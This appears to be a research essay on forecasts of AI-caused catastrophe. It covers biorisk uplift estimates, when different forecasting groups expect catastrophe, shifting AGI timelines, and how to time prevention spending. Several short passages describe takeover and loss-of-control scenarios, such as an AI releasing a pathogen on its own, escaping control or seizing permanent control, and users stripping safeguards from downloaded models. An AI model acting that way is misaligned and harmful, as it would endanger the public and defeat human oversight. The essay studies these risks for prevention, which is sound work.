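The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

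Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk was already 1.5% by then. But when the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts later in 2025, their median estimate was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. People may react much less to an AI milestone than they said they would.

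Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic virology tasks. Of those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. After the forecasters learned the results, the median estimate of outbreak risk among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

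The trial shows that an AI model can score well on a written test without helping novices in the lab. But the trial used models from summer 2025, and newer ones may help more. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

All of these forecasts concern epidemics far below the 10% threshold. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be more than 8,000 times as deadly as one that killed 100,000 people. If the smaller epidemic had a yearly risk of 1.5%, and each tenfold increase in deaths made an epidemic ten times rarer, the risk of the larger one would be about 0.0002% a year, or 0.014% by 2100. In Steinhardt's data, though, disasters that kill 1% of humanity are only four times as rare as those that kill 0.1%. Using that fourfold drop for death tolls up to 1%, and the tenfold drop above that,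 gives about 0.2% by 2100. Both estimates are rough, and a pathogen designed to kill might not follow the pattern of past disasters.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* leads to a similar figure by another method. It estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.0015% yearly chance of killing 800 million people would account for all of those deaths, so on this estimate the added risk of an epidemic that large is at most 0.0015% a year, or about 0.1% by 2100. The estimate assumes pathogens about as complex as influenza, and the expected damage is higher if AI also helps to discover new viruses.

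These figures are far below LEAP's 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and many such attacks might not count as "directly caused" by AI. Anyone who accepts the 5% must expect most of it to come from something else, such as far more capable AI, a state's weapons program or a nuclear war. Williams found a similar mismatch in the tournament. Experts put the overall risk of mass death from pathogens higher than superforecasters did, but the two groups largely agreed about laboratory leaks and biological attacks. Williams suggests that either one of the groups failed to reconcile its total with its estimates for the parts, or the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on its own.

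## When the catastrophe would most likely occur

The historical record gives no reason to expect a disaster in one year of this century rather than another. A forecaster who relied only on that record would spread the risk evenly from 2027 to 2100, which gives a median date of late 2063. Most forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe imply earlier dates, but their medians span about 25 years.

### Five forecasts on one scale

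Most of the groups gave a probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so dividing the first two by the third gives the share of each group's risk through 2100 that falls by 2030 and by 2050. Metaculus users instead forecast the date, so their row is interpolated between the quartiles Metaculus showed in October 2025, which were September 2029, April 2036 and December 2051. The figures in brackets are the average share per year, starting from the date of the forecast.

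| Source | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | After 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% (0.06%) | 34% (1.7%) | 66% (1.3%) | 2062 |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 3% (0.4%) | 39% (1.9%) | 58% (1.2%) | 2058 |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 6% (1.3%) | 34% (1.7%) | 60% (1.2%) | 2059 |
| AIRO's AI models, September 2026 | 4% (0.9%) | 45% (2.3%) | 51% (1.0%) | 2052 |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | 30% (5.8%) | 43.5% (2.2%) | 26.5% (0.5%) | 2036 |
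| Even spread from 2027 | 5% (1.4%) | 27% (1.4%) | 68% (1.4%) | 2063 |

The first four groups put more than half of the risk after 2050, mainly because that period lasts fifty years. Their average risk per year is highest between 2031 and 2050. LEAP's experts spread the risk fairly evenly across the years, so their average for 2031 to 2050 is only slightly higher.

Metaculus users put the most likely years before 2031 and half of the risk before mid-2036. Every forecast puts 34% to 45% of the risk between 2031 and 2050. The forecasts differ mainly in how they divide the rest between the years before 2031 and the years after 2050.

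Multiplying the Metaculus shares by the 8.75% total from the Ragnarök questions gives a 2.6% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, almost nine times the 0.3% from LEAP's experts. By 2050 the Metaculus figure is 6.4%, close to AIRO's 6% and the tournament experts' 5%, although these three sources disagree about timing.

### How reliable the shares are

All the shares except those from Metaculus are ratios of group medians, which may not match the view of any single forecaster. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, from the Forecasting Research Institute, show how large the distortion can be:

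| LEAP experts | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Rapid progress | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Overall | 6% | 34% | 60% |

For a single forecaster, the overall share of the risk that falls after 2050 is a weighted average of the shares in each scenario. If that share is half under both slow and rapid progress, it should be about half under moderate progress too, and so about half overall. But the share calculated from the overall medians is 60%. Rounding alone could explain the mismatch, which would disappear if the median expert had answered 2.5% for 2050 instead of 2%. Differences of ten percentage points between the rows of the first table therefore mean little, but the gap between 6% and 30% before 2031 is too large for rounding to explain.

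Some respondents also paid little attention to the dates. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though any event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

AIRO's models gave probabilities for four dates, so their forecasts show in more detail how the risk changes over time. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures converted into percentage points per year. The risk from other causes is the total risk minus the risk from AI.

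| Period | AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 2031–2050 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2051–2100 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The first row's figures for the next year are probably too low to fit the models' longer forecasts, since there is no obvious reason for nuclear war and natural pandemics to become six times as likely after September 2027. This weakens the case for reading the 0.01% as an estimate that today's AI systems are almost harmless. In the later rows, the risk from AI doubles and then halves while the risk from other causes declines, so the forecasts do seem to put the greatest danger from AI in the 2030s and 2040s.

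### Why Metaculus users expect it sooner

Part of the difference is that few Metaculus users update their answers. Removing the fourteen months that have passed without a catastrophe since the October 2025 curve gives quartiles of early 2031, mid-2038 and mid-2055. The median moves a little over two years later, closing only a small part of the gap. The tournament's forecasts are even older, so updating them would probably bring their dates forward.

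The 164 people who answered the Metaculus question also chose to answer it, and some may consider a catastrophe very likely. That belief alone leads to early dates. With a constant hazard of 6.6% a year from October 2025, the median date would be April 2036, as on Metaculus, with quartiles in early 2030 and in 2046, but a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 99% certain. Someone who puts the total probability at 8.75% can reach the same median only by expecting the danger to fall steeply. The Metaculus forecast probably mixes these two views, and the published quartiles don't show in what proportions.

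Asking for a date directly might also encourage people to imagine a vivid story set in the near future. LEAP partly tests this, because its experts gave direct dates for the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A constant hazard of about 4% a year would produce almost exactly their 62% chance by 2050 and their median date of 2035. So a direct question didn't lead this panel to expect the risk to peak early, although a disaster that today's AI could cause differs from one that kills 800 million people.

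The best explanation is that the groups expect AGI at different times.

| Group | Median date for AGI | Median date for an AI-caused catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 2033 | 2036 |
| Tournament AI experts | 2046 | 2058 |
| LEAP experts | 2050 | 2059 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2060 | 2062 |

The groups that expect AGI sooner also expect a catastrophe sooner. Metaculus users expect AGI 17 years earlier than LEAP's experts do, and a catastrophe 23 years earlier. This is only weak evidence that the two dates are linked, because the definitions of AGI differ and three of the four catastrophe dates are within five years of each other. The wording of the Metaculus question may also strengthen the link, because an AI "failure-mode" brings to mind a powerful system that escapes control.

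However, Metaculus users don't seem to expect extinction soon after AGI. In October 2025, 140 of them put the chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI at 2%. The early catastrophes they forecast are mostly ones that some people survive.

### How AGI dates moved in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 28% chance of AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, by 2030 and a median date of about 2043. A median in the early 2040s was still considered early at the time. The research group Epoch AI considered this forecast the most credible of the judgment-based forecasts it reviewed.

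LEAP's experts still expect AGI later than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI before 2039, 40% before 2050 and 60% before 2065, which leaves 40% for later dates or no AGI this century.

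The definition of AGI is strict, which helps explain the late dates. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. An expert could expect AI to transform most office work by 2035 and still answer 2050.

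But the panel has also underestimated the speed of progress. The survey covered the "time horizon" of AI models, meaning the length of software task, measured in human working time, that they can complete with an 80% success rate. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

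LEAP hasn't yet repeated its AGI question, so nobody can measure how far its forecast dates for AGI have moved. It has repeated a question that rates AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Over nine months, the average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most members of these groups changed their answers by less than a point.

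The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts much more. It mainly forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies' own staff. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before.

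Then, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is the closest to AGI, and the date is about two decades before LEAP's median.

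The main reason for the change was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the fastest version of their model.

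They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress gives the second half of 2027. Extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These dates are close, but some of the methods share evidence, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Since the model's three-month forecast was so wrong, its twelve-month forecast could also be wrong, in either direction.

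LEAP's experts gave their forecasts in the spring, six months before METR's report came out, so the report is still a good reason to expect AGI earlier than they did. It is a weaker reason to adopt 2027 as the date, because automating research inside an AI company is a narrower task than outperforming professionals in every occupation. Warnings of a takeover within three years, such as Paul Christiano's, are much easier to understand if the AI Futures Project's dates are right than if LEAP's are.

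### Will the danger pass?

An earlier date for AGI means an earlier catastrophe only if the risk depends on AGI. How much earlier depends on how that risk changes after AGI arrives.

Suppose the first very capable AI systems are the most dangerous. The hazard rate is low before they exist and rises when they arrive, because their developers have no experience of controlling them and governments have no suitable rules. It falls again if researchers learn how to make such systems safe and countries agree on limits. Since nobody knows when these systems will arrive, a forecaster who holds this view will spread the risk broadly around the most likely dates instead of predicting a sharp peak.

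This is a version of an older idea that people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that civilizations on many planets discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some limit their use and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then become low if humanity survives.

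Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, but future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will grow. Anyone who expects it to fall instead needs a further argument, and Thorstad examines three.

One reason given for expecting the risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that people who make this argument rarely explain why humanity would become wiser or how that would reduce the risk enough. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would protect humanity against asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk from all natural causes in the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

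Thorstad considers the third argument the best. It comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which risk grows with consumption and shrinks with the output of safety work:

risk = δ × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here C is consumption, H is the output of safety work, and δ, ε and β are constants. As a society becomes richer, its people value extra consumption less and survival more, so it should move workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk may rise for a time but eventually falls towards zero.

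Thorstad replies that the dangers people fear most, including AI, come from technology more than from consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that can deflect asteroids could send one towards Earth. The model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but in practice each country would prefer others to pay.

These are good objections to the idea that humanity will eventually be safe for thousands of years, but weaker ones to the idea that risk will rise and then fall this century. Thorstad is discussing a lasting fall in risk from something like 20% a century to 0.1% or less. The Metaculus curve requires the chance of a catastrophe in an average year to fall only about twelvefold between the late 2020s and the second half of the century. Some of the danger may also come from the arrival of a new technology rather than its continued existence,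 and so pass once the transition is over.

In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the most relevant argument, that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. The footnote remains in the later paper *High risk, low reward*. The hazard rate could also fall if AI had taken permanent control without mass killing and had no reason to kill people later. However, even if the danger does pass, it may not do so by 2100, as Thorstad's "several centuries" reminds us.

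Alternatively, the danger may grow as more people gain access to capable AI. The first such system belongs to one company, which can restrict what users do with it. A few years later, other developers have built similar systems, and anyone can download one and remove its restrictions. The number of people who could cause a catastrophe then keeps rising unless defenses improve just as fast. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes a broader version of this problem, in which science gives people "ever more power to both improve and damage the world". Nielsen calls this a recurring challenge that also affects fields such as genetic engineering and nanotechnology. If AI speeds up science, more such technologies will follow, and the hazard rate could keep rising long after AGI.

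### Moving AGI from 2045 to 2030

A hypothetical example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose AGI arrives at the start of either 2030 or 2045, and the hazard rate is 0.02% a year until then. If the danger is temporary, the rate rises to 0.4% a year for the ten years after AGI arrives, then returns to 0.02%. If the danger lasts, the rate rises to 0.1% a year when AGI arrives and stays there until 2100.

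With rates this low, simple addition is accurate enough. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the danger passes, the total is

18 × 0.02% + 10 × 0.4% + 46 × 0.02% ≈ 5.3%

The ten dangerous years contribute 4 of the 5.3 percentage points. The table gives the results for all four cases, with shares rounded to whole numbers.

| After AGI | AGI arrives | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | After 2050 | Median date | Total risk |
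|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger passes | 2045 | 2% | 51% | 48% | 2050 | 5.3% |
| The danger passes | 2030 | 9% | 72% | 19% | 2036 | 5.3% |
| The danger lasts | 2045 | 1% | 15% | 84% | 2071 | 6.0% |
| The danger lasts | 2030 | 2% | 28% | 70% | 2065 | 7.2% |

If the danger from AGI is temporary, having AGI arrive 15 years earlier makes the median date of catastrophe 14 years earlier and leaves the total probability of catastrophe before 2100 unchanged. If the danger lasts, the median date is only six years earlier, but the total probability rises by a fifth because there are more dangerous years before 2100.

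Early AGI may also be more dangerous than late AGI. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) estimated the risk to be 1.75 times as high for AGI arriving in the 2030s as for AGI arriving between 2040 and 2059. If AGI arrives in 2030, raising the hazard rate in the ten dangerous years by the same factor increases the total risk from 5.3% to 8.3% and reduces the share of it after 2050 from 19% to 12%.

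LEAP's forecasts for its rapid-progress scenario resemble a mixture of the two views. In that scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people by 2030, yet half of the risk in the experts' median forecasts still comes after 2050. Those medians imply a risk of about 0.2 percentage points a year until 2050 and 0.1 points a year after that. The typical expert on the panel therefore seems to expect the danger to fall over time, but much more slowly than the Metaculus dates suggest.

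If these medians are a fair guide, an expert who became convinced that AI will reach this level by 2030 would move their median date for a catastrophe from 2059 to about the end of 2050, and raise their estimate of the total risk from 5% to 10%. To put the median date in the 2030s, the expert would also have to believe that the danger mostly passes within a decade or so of AGI.

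## What the timing implies for prevention effort

Funders who want to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe have to decide which years to protect. LEAP's experts put 6% of the risk before 2031, while Metaculus users put about a quarter of it before late 2029. In a simple model, the best choice depends less on this difference than on how much other people will spend later.

In the model, the value of one more unit of effort aimed at a period is the risk in that period multiplied by the share of it that the unit removes. Money spent in one period can be aimed at a later one. A 2027 grant to train treaty negotiators, for example, is mostly aimed at the 2030s and 2040s.

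### Dividing $100

Suppose that risk is equally easy to reduce in every period, and that each doubling of spending on a period removes the same share of that period's risk. If s is a period's share of the total risk and x is the spending aimed at it, the value of one more dollar is proportional to s ÷ x. Moving money from a period with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio reduces the total risk, so the best split makes the ratio equal in every period. Each period's share of the budget then equals its share of the risk.

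| Risk in | LEAP experts | Metaculus users |
|---|---|---|
| The years to about 2030 | $6 | $25 |
| About 2030 to 2050 | $34 | $50 |
| Later | $60 | $25 |

For Metaculus, the periods end in September 2029 and December 2051.

Now suppose a foundation follows LEAP's split but the Metaculus dates are the better ones. The result is only as good as the best split of a smaller budget, and the model gives the size of that budget as a fraction of the real one:

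(6/25)^0.25 × (34/50)^0.5 × (60/25)^0.25 ≈ 0.72

A foundation that follows LEAP when Metaculus is right in effect wastes 28% of its money, and one that follows Metaculus when LEAP is right wastes 27%. A budget split halfway between the two wastes about 7% in either case, so a funder who can't decide which group to believe loses little by compromising.

Giving later deaths less weight doesn't change much either. Discounting them at 1% a year turns LEAP's split into about $8, $41 and $51. But the answer changes completely without the model's assumption that today's funders control all the money anyone will ever spend on the problem.

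### Leaving later risks to later people

Suppose people today have $100, and people after 2030 will add $400 against the risk from 2031 to 2050 and $2,000 against the risk after that. With LEAP's shares, the best way to spend today's $100 is now $75 on the risk to 2030, $25 on the risk from 2031 to 2050, and nothing on later risk. One more dollar is then worth 6 ÷ 75 = 0.08 in the first period and 34 ÷ 425 = 0.08 in the second, but only 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03 after 2050. Spending on the risk to 2030 has risen from $6 to $75 with no change in the forecast. The dollar amounts are invented, but the shift toward earlier years doesn't depend on them, because only people alive now can act on a danger that arrives in 2029.

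Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument with estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared work that helps if AI of roughly human level arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work that helps if it arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). He multiplied three ratios, using the median estimate for each:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
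|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How well today's work fits the soon problem ÷ how well it fits the later one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| All effort the later problem will get ÷ all effort the soon problem will get | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The product is about 3.3, so a dollar spent on the risk from AI arriving soon did roughly three times as much good as a dollar spent on the risk from AI arriving later, even though the researchers thought later arrival was much more likely.

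Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth. If each field grows in proportion to the work already done in it, a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later, so the large amount of work expected in the future no longer makes work on the later problem less valuable today. The comparison then depends on how much work each field has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. He also warned that replacing one researcher's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

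The inputs are now eleven years old. LEAP's dates for AGI imply roughly a 35% chance of AGI in the next 20 years and a 45% chance later this century, so the first ratio rises from 0.22 to almost 0.8. With the other medians unchanged, both calculations would favor the soon problem, by about 12 to 1 and 2.3 to 1. But far more people now work on the safety of systems that already exist or soon will, so the soon problem may have received more past work than the later one. If it has received twice as much, the growth calculation favors the later problem again.

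The philosopher Toby Ord argued for patience in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called people "nearsighted" about time because they can't see distant dangers in detail. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may learn that AI wasn't the biggest threat, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of future work. He concluded that early effort should go mostly into choosing a direction, gaining skills and influence, and attracting people and money. He made an exception for research that must be done in sequence, since hiring more people later can't make up for a late start.

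Ord assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on surveys that put human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. Those dates are now 14 and 24 years away, and Metaculus users expect AGI in 2033. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to about $1.40 by 2033 but to $5 by 2059, the median date for a catastrophe in LEAP's forecasts. Ord's advice still holds for dangers in the second half of the century, but for those in the next few years, direct work has become more valuable relative to recruitment.

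Money saved for later prevention work can also be lost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* names the FTX Foundation as a funder, and that foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. The paper reports that funding in the effective altruism movement grew by an estimated 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but it still concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

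Ord's case for waiting depends on the missing knowledge arriving in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the key answers to come too late. Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. If the only convincing test of whether people can control such a system is to build one, waiting for better information is a poor strategy. This objection applies mainly to loss of control, because knowledge about pandemics and nuclear accidents builds up before the worst happens.

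An early catastrophe would also wreck plans meant for later decades. The timing shares already account for this because they count only the first catastrophe, so subtracting it again would double-count it. The effect is small in LEAP's forecasts, which put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. If that chance were 50%, a plan for the 2050s would lose half its expected value.

### How much weight to give early AGI

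Early action becomes much more urgent if AGI is a year or two away. In November 2026, a week after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Jurkovic argues that, on that timeline, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment.

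Jurkovic thinks most people without technical jobs in AI safety are working on plans that can't produce results that quickly. He wants them to press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California's government for a law or an executive order. He thinks lobbying the federal government would make sense mainly after a major incident. In his view, outside researchers should develop ways to measure AI progress and computing use, which a pause would require, and look for evidence of danger inside the companies. He still wants some people to work on alignment in case superintelligence arrives without a pause.

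Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too thin for anyone to be sure when AI will transform the world. He concludes that people who want the transition to go well should plan as a group for a wide range of dates and spread their effort across different kinds of work.

The two can agree on the dates and still disagree about what to do. Suppose there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and a catastrophe is twice as likely if AGI comes that early, which is close to the ratio Metaculus users give for the late 2020s compared with the 2030s. If effort is equally useful in both cases, the early case deserves

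(0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 46%

of the budget. If a dollar removes only a fifth as much of the risk when there is so little time, the early case deserves 15%. So the dispute is largely about whether anything useful can happen in a year.

Prevention efforts that must succeed within months may fail, because governments rarely pass strict laws in six months and a company that stops AI development alone may fall behind its rivals. But if few people are trying, the most promising attempts may still be available, which is a reason to expect more from additional funding. A person's skills also matter. Someone who already knows California's legislators can act within months, while a student who abandons a doctorate to do the same work probably adds little and gives up the chance to contribute in the 2030s.

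Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort based on AI coming soon would "look silly" if it didn't, and would make later warnings harder to believe. But he thought the bias against preparing for early AI was probably stronger, since few people want to devote years to a scenario that will most likely look foolish in hindsight. The early scenario had few supporters when he wrote that in 2015. Now that leading researchers and company staff talk openly about 2027 and 2028, the fear of looking foolish may push people towards early dates instead.

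A reasonable compromise is to give early AGI more weight than LEAP's 6%, but to choose work that would still be useful in 2035, such as measuring AI progress and investigating incidents inside companies. A campaign whose only goal is a pause by next summer would meet that standard only if it left behind a law or agreement that governments could use later.

### How long each measure takes

A preventive measure can reduce only the risk that remains when the measure is ready. The table compares how much of the risk remains under the LEAP and Metaculus dates, assuming no catastrophe happens before 2027. The lead times are rough guesses.

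| Measure | Ready in | Risk still ahead: LEAP | Risk still ahead: Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models, DNA screening, incident response | 1 year | 99% | 93% |
| Alignment research, treaties, pandemic defenses | 5 years | 93% | 72% |
| Training a new generation of researchers and officials | 15 years | 76% | 44% |
| Institutions with long experience of managing AI | 30 years | 53% | 24% |

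If each measure cost the same and worked equally well once ready, the fastest would be worth about four times as much as the slowest under the Metaculus dates, and less than twice as much under LEAP's. Waiting five years loses little of the benefit under LEAP's dates but more than a quarter of it under the Metaculus dates.

However, the table assumes that the fast measures last, which makes them look better than they are. A filter that stops a 2027 model from helping with a pathogen may be useless against a 2040 model, or against a model that anyone can download and alter. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that, for risks in general, the mechanism can change over time. Climate change, for instance, would do great damage in the next decade only through unexpected feedback effects, but could do it later through the steady build-up of emissions. Similarly, rules for a few large companies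 might be enough in 2029 but not in 2060, if dangerous AI has spread by then.

Some measures that can be taken quickly concern AI systems that do AI research, because these systems could bring the danger forward. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports a two-day workshop at which 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government broadly agreed on two danger thresholds and four policy recommendations for such systems. Since AI now does a growing share of AI research, there is little time to apply such precautions, even if a catastrophe is decades away.

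Another option is to tie the start of regulation to forecasts of risk. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside body, possibly a government agency, build forecasting systems from advanced AI models and give them read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters, such as a biological one, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on with its plans. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation before anyone had seen the dangerous ability in use. Companies would be free of the restrictions until the year AGI came, whether that was 2028 or 2050.

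The proposal depends on forecasts that are accurate when the stakes are high, and on forecasting systems that don't share the faults of the models they evaluate. A company could also keep its riskiest plans out of its research notes. But the forecasts cover months instead of decades, so the agency could compare the estimates for minor incidents with what happened and learn from its mistakes.

A few other measures are worthwhile whichever date is right. Pandemic defenses, such as faster vaccine production and cleaner indoor air, would save lives in a natural outbreak even if AI never caused one. Requiring people to confirm a missile warning through independent sensors reduces the danger from a faulty AI, whether it comes in 2028 or 2070. Ord thinks nearsightedness matters least when building up money, political influence and trained people, because these can move from one problem to another.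 Alignment research is harder to judge, because methods that work on any capable system would last, but a fix for one model's faults might be obsolete within a year.

Plans that deliver all their benefit at once are the most sensitive to the dates. A 30-year program to build an institution loses about three-quarters of its value if the Metaculus dates are right, unless it produces something useful along the way. Starting with a small working inspectorate and expanding it would preserve much more value than spending ten years on a perfect charter.

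### What evidence there is that precautions work

The experts in the MIT and Queensland survey rated each risk a second time, assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" against it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under that assumption, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 falls from 18 to 5. The remaining five are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. All 24 risks stay above 5%.

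These thresholds set limits on how much the experts think precautions can achieve. They put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% without new precautions and still above 10% with them, a reduction of less than 54%. The risk from competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries, falls from 16.6% to 10% or less, a reduction of at least about 40%. The second estimate seems optimistic, because MIT's own summary suggests that such rivalry may be difficult to address through safeguards on AI models alone, since any developer who slows down to invest in safety falls behind competitors.

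MIT says most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. That is a fair argument for action on weapons, but it is less convincing for harms that count as catastrophes because they cause $100 billion in losses, since societies tolerate hurricanes of that size. The experts also considered only a five-year period and much smaller disasters, so their answers are weak evidence about slower precautions or about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

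Biosecurity experts were more hopeful about epidemics. They expected safeguards and DNA screening to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The difference between nine-tenths and roughly half makes sense if specific dangers that can be controlled at a known step, such as the sale of synthetic DNA, are easier to reduce than "dangerous capabilities" in general.

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes two days of scenario planning in which professional forecasters and other experts compared policies. They were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and about limits on how outside software can call a model, which are meant to stop the model from improving itself. They noted that export controls might hamper open-source projects. The workshop took place before most of the present evidence existed, so its ranking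 is mainly of historical interest.

For AIRO's launch, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI models how various policies would change the risk. It describes these forecasts as preliminary, and even final ones would need careful reading because AI models may be weaker at conditional questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute tested AI models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

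A perfectly accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. In Alexander's example, if a party tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, a bad economy will often follow its victories even if its policies help.

The same thing could happen with AI laws. Suppose a strict law always halves the risk. In dangerous conditions the risk is 4% without the law, and in safer conditions it is 1%. The two sets of conditions are equally likely, but governments pass the law in 80% of dangerous cases and only 20% of safer ones. The correct forecasts are then

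with the law: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%

without the law: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%

A reader who compared the two would conclude that the law slightly raises the risk. The same caution applies to LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. A risk of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress doesn't show that a law to slow AI down would lower the risk by eight percentage points, because progress might be slow for other reasons, such as a technical obstacle that also limits what AI can destroy.

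AI models could partly solve this problem by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Nobody can rerun history to check the answers, so the institute is testing the method on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing. Success there would be encouraging, although an AI company's rules can change, unlike the game's.

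### How much to spend

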